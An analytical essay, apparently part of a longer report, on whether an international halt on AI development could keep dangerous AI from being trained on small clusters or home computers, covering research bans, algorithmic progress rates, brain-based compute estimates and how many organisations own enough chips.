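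### Whether more thought can replace experiments

Researchers who lose most of their compute might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research to learn whether AI researchers could speed up progress while compute stayed fixed, but σ also determines how far researchers could make up for lost compute.

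In their model, research compute K and labour H combine into an effective research effort

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is zero, the scarcer input sets the limit and more of the other adds nothing.

Suppose compute and researchers matter equally at first, and a halt then removes 99 percent of research compute while every researcher keeps working. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, effective research effort falls to 35 percent of its old level. If σ is zero, it falls to 1 percent. If progress is proportional to effort, required compute that had been falling threefold a year would fall 1.5-fold a year in the first case and 1.01-fold in the second. Closing the gap between 10,000 H100s and a home computer would then take 27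 to 30 years in the first case and about a thousand years in the second.

Both values of σ come from Whitfill and Wu. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one for each company and year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, and the equation they fitted is

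ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the average wage and r the price of compute. They found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to replace each other easily.

They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This model gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results differ so much because the price of a FLOP fell while frontier models grew, and the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' wages.

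The data can't show which model is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs under study. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how staff numbers changed with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the growth of frontier models, and that omission is hard to defend.

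Even if the second model is right, a suppressor may not benefit much. In that model, progress depends on the ratio of research compute to the size of the AI models that researchers are trying to improve. A group that loses 99 percent of its compute and also aims for AI models a hundredth as large can run as many relevant experiments as before. People who intend to train a dangerous AI on a small cluster can test the methods they need on that cluster, without knowing what works at 10^26 FLOP. The second model therefore predicts a near standstill only in research on AI models of the old size.

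*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a conclusion more favorable to a suppressor. It studies METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task (in human working time) AI can complete. Both the time horizon and training compute grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. The paper assumes that investment in compute spills over into better algorithms, and derives that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other. Taken literally, this means AI's ability would stop improving once compute stopped growing.

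That goes well beyond the data, and Whitfill and colleagues call their experimental support limited. If two quantities have always risen together, their history is little help in predicting what happens to one when the other stops rising. The model also describes the best AI of each year, whereas a suppressor cares about how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability.

### Research by AI systems

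All these estimates describe research by people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, though they consider 2024 borderline. As an early example of AI contributing, they cite AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found better algorithms in 2025, cutting the training time of language models by 1 percent. The gain was small and came from a company with enormous clusters, but AI models have become far more capable since then.

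After a halt, small groups would have to rely on models they can download, because a government could order companies to shut down their online services. Downloadable models lag the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. If the lag in research ability is similar, small groups would start with AI models about as good at research as the best public ones from a few months before the halt. That would be valuable to an amateur with no expert to ask.

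AI that chose experiments well would save compute. But even if it doubled what researchers learn from each FLOP, the 99 percent loss of compute in the example above would still be equivalent to a 98 percent loss.

AI also supplies research labour, and how much this helps again depends on σ. If AI made total research labour ten times as large and σ were 2.58, research effort would be more than three times its level before the halt, even with almost all the experiment compute gone. If σ were zero, the extra labour would make no difference.

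Research labour is limited too. AI systems that do research run on chips, and a small group has to divide its chips between running them and running experiments. The largest downloadable models need far more memory than a home computer has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that human labour could become the bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. After a halt, the AI systems available to do research would stop improving unless the small groups trained better models themselves.

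Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let existing AI services keep running, because as of August 2025 models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance work on superintelligence just by running. They acknowledge that if AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. A coalition that began its halt today would have to decide whether people may ask the permitted chatbots how to train AI with less compute, and nobody can monitor such questions when the model runs on the user's own hardware.

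### Forbidding the research itself

To address premise 2, the treaty would make the research illegal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because they fear steady progress, sudden jumps, and approaches other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that need little compute from the start. Their example of a jump is the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate cut the required compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual pace.

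Article VIII of the draft restricts any research that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. It also covers research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and training methods that spread the work over scattered computers to avoid monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A technical body would sort restricted work into a controlled category, which governments must monitor, and a banned one. The draft also prohibits helping with banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

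The same body would keep a list of approved techniques. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code, and the run could use only methods on the list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Smaller runs would need no approval, so the list would not apply to them. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Wherever Barnett gives a FLOP figure for an improvement in the table above, the experiments behind it used far less than that.

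Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. How feasible this is depends on how many people they would have to watch, and the draft gives several counts.

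| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing frontier models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from taking the 2,708 contributors that six companies named in their reports on major models and rounding up generously for the companies that publish no such lists. The smallest figure relies on an interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute.

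These small groups are the right ones to watch if the danger is a secret frontier project, but they are less relevant to the slow improvement of methods for small clusters. Inventing such methods doesn't require experience running 10,000 chips, and a good doctoral student with a few H100s can contribute. The number of conference attendees is a better guide to how many people could do this work than the number of company staff, though it omits talented people who never go to conferences.

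The draft cites several precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. An international centre set up in 1994 found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Biologists at the Asilomar conference of 1975 voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

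The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the plan look better than it is, because a physicist who knows how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, while a researcher with a better training method needs only a computer to test it. Cryptography is a closer match. The United States used its arms export rules until 1996 to hold back the wider development of encryption, but strong encryption software still spread around the world during those years.

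An imperfect ban can still be useful. Because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a paid job, Scher and colleagues expect that governments could achieve something by making this work socially unacceptable, starting with funding and publishing it. Secrecy would also make the remaining work less productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model, includes a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which parallel efforts partly repeat each other, so twice the research yields less than twice the progress. Groups that can't publish would presumably repeat each other's work, including the failures, far more often than researchers do today.

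If a ban and the loss of the large companies cut progress to a tenth of its former pace, required compute would take ten years to fall threefold instead of one, and the gap between a large cluster and a home computer would take about a century to close. No study shows that a ban would slow progress this much. According to the draft, its verification methods are weakest for the smallest projects. An alternative approach to AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and intelligence agencies are much better at noticing large projects.

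### Limiting compute instead

Forethought argues that a research ban is less necessary if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because a limit on training compute already slows progress. Using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, it calculates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, progress at constant compute would be much slower even than that.

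This weakens the case for a ban but doesn't remove it. Even 1.6-fold progress a year compounds to a factor of 110 in ten years and more than a million in thirty, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The argument also covers only average progress, so it doesn't address the risk of a single large invention or an entirely different kind of AI, which are the other two reasons for the ban. Forethought itself warns that past gains may be a poor guide if each level of compute has its own set of methods to discover.

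The second half of Forethought's reply concerns plans that let training compute keep growing. The main example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a joint agreement called Plan A. According to Forethought, training runs in the scenario grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP in 2035. Meanwhile, the two governments hold back algorithmic progress because they want most improvement to come from compute, which they can count and inspect.

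Forethought doubts that researchers with so much compute could avoid finding better algorithms. It argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat older designs about a hundredfold, and almost anyone who tried it would notice. More compute makes such methods easier to recognise and makes new ones feasible. A research ban would therefore be least effective under the plan that leaves researchers the most compute, which is also the plan that relies most on the ban.

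The AI Futures Project also expects methods to leak. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach secret projects. The share would be about 67 percent if companies had to publish nearly everything. It would fall to 47 percent if researchers worked inside guarded sites but could go home, since they would remember what they learned, and to 14 percent if nobody could leave or send messages. The project still recommends publishing almost everything, because outsiders could then check whether the AI is safe and companies would gain less from racing to discover secrets. It would limit leaks mainly by reducing how many new methods are developed.

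A critic replying to the announcement of *AI 2040* wanted secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for passing on what they know. The critic argued that AI has advanced because laboratories gave their ideas away, and cited Google's publication of the Transformer as the clearest example. A co-author of the scenario answered that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to them if there were political will for them. Another participant warned that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories and someone there found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret.

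A different commenter proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research continue, and guessed that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A follow-up from the project, *Additional research for Plan A*, calls a variant of this proposal more enforceable than the project's own version. That seems right, since inspectors can find data centres more easily than they can detect research. But such a plan accepts premise 2 and only slows the fall in required compute.

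Scott Alexander (2026), who did some of the writing for the scenario, also accepts in *Introducing Plan A* that algorithms would keep improving. He expects that AI which now needs a data centre the size of a city may later need only a university's hardware. He argues that agreements that don't rely on trust would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Some cheap measures would slow the process, but stopping it completely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. He concludes that governments should achieve whatever they want from an agreement within a few decades.

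### What is already public

No ban can recall methods that are already published. Barnett could do his study because the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had described their training in great detail, and those descriptions are on computers all over the world. Scher and colleagues note that about 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in machine learning, and that a leading site for sharing AI models and data had 8 million users in April 2025. Their treaty also allows people to keep using released models and prohibits only large modifications, defined as further training with more than 10^23 FLOP.

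The compute needed could fall somewhat even if all new research ended, because few small projects use the best published methods and combining those methods well takes time. The companies also have unpublished methods, which their former employees would remember. Downloadable models are three to seven months behind closed ones. If public methods are equally far behind private ones, leaking all the private methods would cut the compute outsiders need by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, assuming algorithmic progress reduces it threefold a year, or by up to 3.8 assuming tenfold. Outsiders would gain this only once, and any further reduction would require new discoveries.

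## How little compute a dangerous AI could need

Premise 3 holds only if a home computer could supply the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous AI. Nobody knows how to calculate that minimum. Estimates usually start from the human brain, which learns and thinks on about 20 watts and so shows that general intelligence doesn't require a data centre.

### The brain as a computer

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compares four methods of estimating. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and the method he relies on most counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and an average synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total. If reproducing the effect of each signal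 takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gives less weight to a second method, which takes the compute AI needs to imitate one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third method sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase information. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much compute is needed, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

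An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so one chip is fast enough on the central estimate. A home computer is a tenth to a third as fast, which is a little too slow for the central estimate but more than enough for the lowest. If matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, it would require a hundred H100s. Other people's guesses vary about as much. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 forecasters estimated the speed an AI would need to match humans five years after the first AI did so. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

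All these numbers are for running an AI that already exists. Carlsmith points out that training takes far more compute, and gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and about 10^19, a billion times as much, to train.

### A lifetime of learning

Brains also train themselves, so one can estimate the compute that this takes. Ajeya Cotra did so in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to become a fully mature adult. Using Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain's computation over that time comes to

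10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need two years at full speed to reach that cap.

The result is proportional to the estimate of the brain's speed, and each end of Carlsmith's range is a factor of 100 from the middle.

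| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 17 minutes | 1–3 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 28 hours | 100–300 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 4 months | 10,000–30,000 years |

If the central figure is right, a small company could do the training, but a household would have far too little compute. A patient person could do it at home only if the low-end figure is right. For premise 3 to hold at the central figure, researchers would have to find a way of learning several hundred times more efficient than the brain's, or home computers would have to become that much faster.

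Cotra herself thought 10^24 FLOP was far too low. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and after a further adjustment got a median of about 10^28. According to Epoch AI, she gave this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5 percent. She gave another 65 percent to three hypotheses in which an AI with the brain's processing power learns about as slowly as today's neural networks. Their central values run from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her overall estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

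Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how quickly a machine can learn. Raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) contrasts this with an estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that training an AI would take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a year of thought takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training would then take 6 × 10^23 FLOP if the ratio is 20, close to the lifetime figure, and about 10^31 FLOP if it is 300 million, close to the lowest of Cotra's three neural network hypotheses.

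Cotra also assumed that the fall in required compute would level off. Under the lifetime anchor, she capped the reduction from better algorithms at a factor of 100, from 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to 10^26 FLOP by the end of the century. A home computer would need at least 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so on her assumptions premise 3 is false for the foreseeable future.

That limit was a guess, and it came from what she described as the least researched part of her model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies her forecast of algorithmic progress as the main error. She expected about 1.3-fold a year, and the later estimate was threefold. At that rate, the hundredfold gain she allowed for the whole century would take a little over four years and would have been reached in 2024. No measurement since then suggests a limit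 at that point.

Cotra had two main reasons for distrusting the lifetime anchor. First, given how neural networks learn, 10^24 FLOP would be enough only if a surprisingly small model could learn everything from feedback that arrived within seconds. Second, the computation would have cost only about $10 million in 2019, so some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) argues that both reasons assume today's learning methods. If the brain uses a fundamentally different method, the scaling laws of neural networks don't apply to it, and no company could have used it because nobody knows how it works.

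Developers have since trained several models with roughly a lifetime's worth of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did well on tests, but it doesn't match an educated adult at everything an adult can do. So a lifetime's compute was not enough to reach that level with 2025 methods. This agrees with Cotra, who estimated what existing methods would need, and doesn't contradict Byrnes, who has an undiscovered method in mind.

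### Objections to reasoning from brains

However, a baby doesn't start from nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of Cotra's report, points out that the brain's structure already reflects what our ancestors experienced. If evolution counts as part of the training, the total is about 10^41 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s 300 trillion years to perform. This figure comes from multiplying the roughly 10^16 seconds that animals with nerve cells have existed by Cotra's assumptions that about 10^20 of them were alive at any moment and that their brains averaged 10^5 FLOP/s, roughly the level of a tiny worm.

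However, evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and most of it has nothing to do with thinking. People are better described as inheriting a compact design for a brain that learns. Researchers have to find such a design only once, and anyone who copies it later needs only enough compute for a lifetime of learning. The evolutionary total is therefore a better guide to how hard the discovery might be than to how much compute a small project would need afterwards.

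The design could still be complicated. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk by a neuroscience researcher, proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, which are measures of error or success that guide learning. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to learn what the animal needs. Researchers would have to discover these functions or invent replacements, and a learning rule might be of little use without them.

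A second objection is that brains and chips do different kinds of work. A critic who commented on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* noted that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most cells silent at any moment, so a chip imitating it would waste much of its capacity. Chips also keep their memory apart from their processors, whereas a synapse both stores information and acts on it. A 2022 graphics card could perform about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory.

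The difference may also favour chips, since an AI need not copy the brain cell by cell. Byrnes compares this with emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. One programmer's faithful emulator struggled to run at full speed on a PC with a thousand times the console's clock speed, but rougher emulators had run the same games well enough in the 1990s on PCs only about eight times as fast as the console. He thinks that using the brain's learning method directly might take a hundredth of the compute needed to simulate its cells, though he admits he offers no justification for that number.

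Memory is a harder problem for Byrnes's view. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming card. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, too much for one card, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If the AI had to store something for every synapse, it would need 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of roughly 125 to 1,250 H100s. Byrnes still gives a 75 percent probability that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the software efficient.

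A dangerous AI could need less compute than the human brain, because evolution didn't select the brain for skill at science or programming. Byrnes estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows by how much. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if human researchers eventually got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks this might take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes found no published calculation by Yudkowsky supporting this.

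Even a correct estimate of the compute needed would not show when dangerous AI will arrive. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as large as the Moon. A natural example can show that something is possible without showing which of its features matter. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and no simulation based on any of them comes close to matching a cortex's abilities.

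### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, Byrnes (2025) draws stronger conclusions from the brain than almost anyone else in AI safety. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a different, much more efficient kind of AI. He reasons that the cortex is a largely uniform learning system that starts out random, and that one brain design, hardly changed since the Stone Age, was enough to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that current AI lacks.

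Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10^21. The card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so one card would need about a year. He also expects training to take only a couple of weeks, which at this amount of compute would require about 25 cards. Either setup would fit in a basement, and the training run would fall below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require inspection of the code.

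This is 400 times less than the lifetime figure because Byrnes prefers a lower estimate of the brain's speed and expects software to use the same method more efficiently than nerve cells can. Both assumptions could be right, but he describes the result as a guess based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

If he is right, the compute needed for dangerous AI would drop suddenly, from more than any existing cluster can supply to an amount that tens of thousands of groups around the world could obtain. Suppression would therefore not widen gradually from large companies to small ones. He expects the new method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and perhaps in no time at all. That might take 30 person-years of work or less. A coalition that lowered its compute limits each year, in step with measured progress, would get almost no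 warning.

A halt directed at large language models might not slow this kind of research. Byrnes thinks the research depends on people who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he sees no realistic way to regulate them. Some of them already present their work as a safer alternative to language models, so he worries that campaigns against today's AI could win them support. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows.

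### The case for continuity

Most AI safety researchers expect dangerous AI to come from further development of today's models. One argument they give is that the rewards for finding a far better method are so large that someone would already have found it if it existed. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, which could have come decades earlier. He also suggests that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, might have an elegant solution that everyone had missed. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This fits his point that good ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but it seems to count against his view that AI trained on human text is naturally limited to existing human knowledge.

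Recent history is also evidence for continuity. In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander finds no change since 2020 large enough to count as a new paradigm. The biggest departure from trend came around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more compute while answering, but he considers even that too small to count. Improvement has come mainly from more compute and from methods whose value researchers can express as a multiple of compute.

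Critics of Byrnes's essay also questioned its neuroscience. Some think the cortex does roughly what a language model does, building a general predictive model of the world, and that the important differences lie elsewhere in the brain. If so, the missing parts might add to existing AI rather than replace it. One critic noted that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better, which suggests that they share a limit that a new design would not remove. Byrnes's supporters replied that the limit could come from the whole approach these designs share.

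Six years without a new paradigm is decent evidence that none will arrive in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the decades for which a coalition might want to halt AI. Experiments that use a human lifetime's worth of compute have also only recently become affordable. One critic who expects gradual progress estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 within five years. Many more people will be able to test brain-like methods at close to full scale than could in 2020.

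The two camps also disagree about who would find a new method, which matters to a suppressor. Many who expect continuity think AI systems of the present kind will do the research, in which case stopping the frontier companies would delay the discovery, perhaps by a long time. Byrnes expects people to make the discovery with little help from such systems. If he is right, closing the companies would delay it much less, and might push some of their researchers into the work he fears.

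### What a home computer can train today

GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a once-advanced language model that people can now train at home. In January 2026, a nanochat run matched it in three hours. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, partly because hardware became cheaper. In March, a change of training text helped cut the time to about two hours, and Apidog, a software company's blog, reports a later record of 1.65 hours.

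Eight H100s at full speed do about 5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. On the same assumptions as before, a home computer would now need two to six days instead of three to ten. The time needed has nearly halved since January, so the compute needed has not yet reached its minimum, even for a seven-year-old capability that volunteers have worked hard to make more efficient to train.

The model that nanochat produces has modest capabilities. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for nanochat, compares it with a "kindergartener". Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-4 could ever threaten anyone in the sense that concerns a suppressor, although GPT-4 took at least 200,000 times as much compute as the latest nanochat run. A fall in the compute needed to train a model like nanochat's is therefore weak evidence about the compute needed for a system able to overpower humanity.

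### Running a model is much cheaper than training it

People with a good home computer can already run models far beyond anything they could train. Willison, for example, has run Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop, and that model scores not far below the best models of any size on the Artificial Analysis index. Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at the usual precision of 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits loses some accuracy but cuts the total to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

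Training the same model at home would not be feasible. If Alibaba used as much text as it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, because each token passes through about nine times as many weights as in that model. One home computer would need roughly 700 to 2,200 years. It would also run out of memory, because a standard training program stores several extra numbers for each weight. The total is about 16 bytes per weight, or more than 400 gigabytes for 27 billion weights.

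Memory speed limits how fast the card can run the model, because the card has to read every weight from memory to generate each token. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 74 tokens per second for a single answer, even though its processor could handle many more. At that speed, the 60 million tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B generated for the Artificial Analysis tests would take more than nine days, although working on several answers at once would take less time.

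A small model also has less room for knowledge. A 13.5-gigabyte file can't hold more than 13.5 gigabytes of information, however good the training, and much of that space must go to skills such as grammar and programming. Rare facts are the most likely to be lost. A user can partly make up for this by giving the model a library of documents or access to the internet, but that works less well when the model lacks the skill to use what it finds. Byrnes thinks the ability that matters most for catastrophic risk is working out how to do something unfamiliar, which depends less on stored facts.

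For anyone trying to suppress dangerous AI, the compute needed for training is the main barrier only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, the weights could leak, and anyone with enough hardware to run the model could use it. Byrnes argues that this would happen sooner or later, and that people could then modify the model with far less compute than it took to train. If so, it hardly matters in the long run whether training takes 20 times as much compute as running the model for a year or several hundred million times as much.

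A coalition would still like to know which computers it can safely ignore. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* compares this problem to handling uranium, where engineers have a field devoted to preventing accidental chain reactions. AI has no equivalent field. According to the essay, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe, while any of the ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run an extremely powerful AI. Today's gaming PCs are somewhere between the two.

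## From required compute to the number of capable owners

Any estimate of when home computers could train dangerous AI depends on how much compute the first dangerous AI is assumed to take. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10^27 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run. Suppose also that a very good gaming card can sustain 10^14 FLOP/s. Running all year, the card would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the required compute would have to fall 320,000-fold before its owner could train an equally capable system in that time.

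### From 10^27 FLOP to one gaming card

If the required compute falls by a factor a every year and the gap is G, the number of years until one card is enough is

T = log G / log a.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 48 |
| 2-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold | 11.5 |
| 10-fold | 5.5 |

The slowest rate is about what Byrnes attributes to better learning algorithms alone. The threefold rate comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for all training. The choice of rate matters much more than the amount of compute the first dangerous system needs. If that system takes 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^27, the timetable at the threefold rate grows by only 2.1 years.

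An owner willing to let the card run for ten years would usually do better to start later, because better methods arrive in the meantime. Delaying a run of R years by a short time shortens it by R × ln(a) times the delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, anyone planning a run longer than about 11 months would therefore finish sooner by waiting. At 1.3-fold a year the limit is just under four years, so a patient owner gains somewhat from a longer run if progress is slow.

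The assumption most likely to fail is that the rate stays constant. The falls researchers have measured at a fixed level of ability are far smaller than 320,000-fold. The compute needed to match AlexNet, for example, fell 44-fold in seven years. Required compute may fall quickly while followers copy the pioneer, more slowly as training runs shrink or a halt takes effect, and then suddenly if someone invents another method as important as the Transformer.

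Suppose the required compute falls tenfold a year for two years, threefold a year for the next three, and 1.6-fold a year after that. It drops from 10^27 to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the first five years, but one gaming card becomes sufficient only after 15 years. A coalition that extrapolated the average rate of the first five years would expect this in year eight. If progress instead started slowly and a breakthrough came late, the same method would lead the coalition to expect it too late, which is a worse mistake than expecting it too early.

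### How many owners there are at each stage

Training runs don't use chips at full speed. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, as much as four of these gaming cards. At that rate, about 80,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP in a year. The largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024, Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, was that size. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then.

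Very few organisations own that much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else shared about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 72 more owners with 80,000 each. The real number is probably one or two dozen, because this capacity is spread very unevenly. xAI alone had around 550,000 in two facilities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the world total, or about a million, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

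Some companies can train at this scale without owning the chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rented almost all of them. Smaller projects can rent too, so before a halt, the number of people who can do a training run depends more on how many have the money than on how many own the hardware. A coalition that controlled the large data centres could end most of this renting, and ownership would then matter more.

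The next stage is a university or a small firm with about 1,000 H100s, which would cost $25 million at the $25,000 each that Epoch AI uses for its cost estimates. The same 5.8 million H100-equivalents could supply at most 5,800 such owners. A wealthy individual might spend $400,000 on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. At most 360,000 people or organisations outside the five giants could have had that many, and a reasonable guess is that tens of thousands did. Millions of people are rich enough to buy 16 H100s, but a million such buyers would need 16 million, most of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

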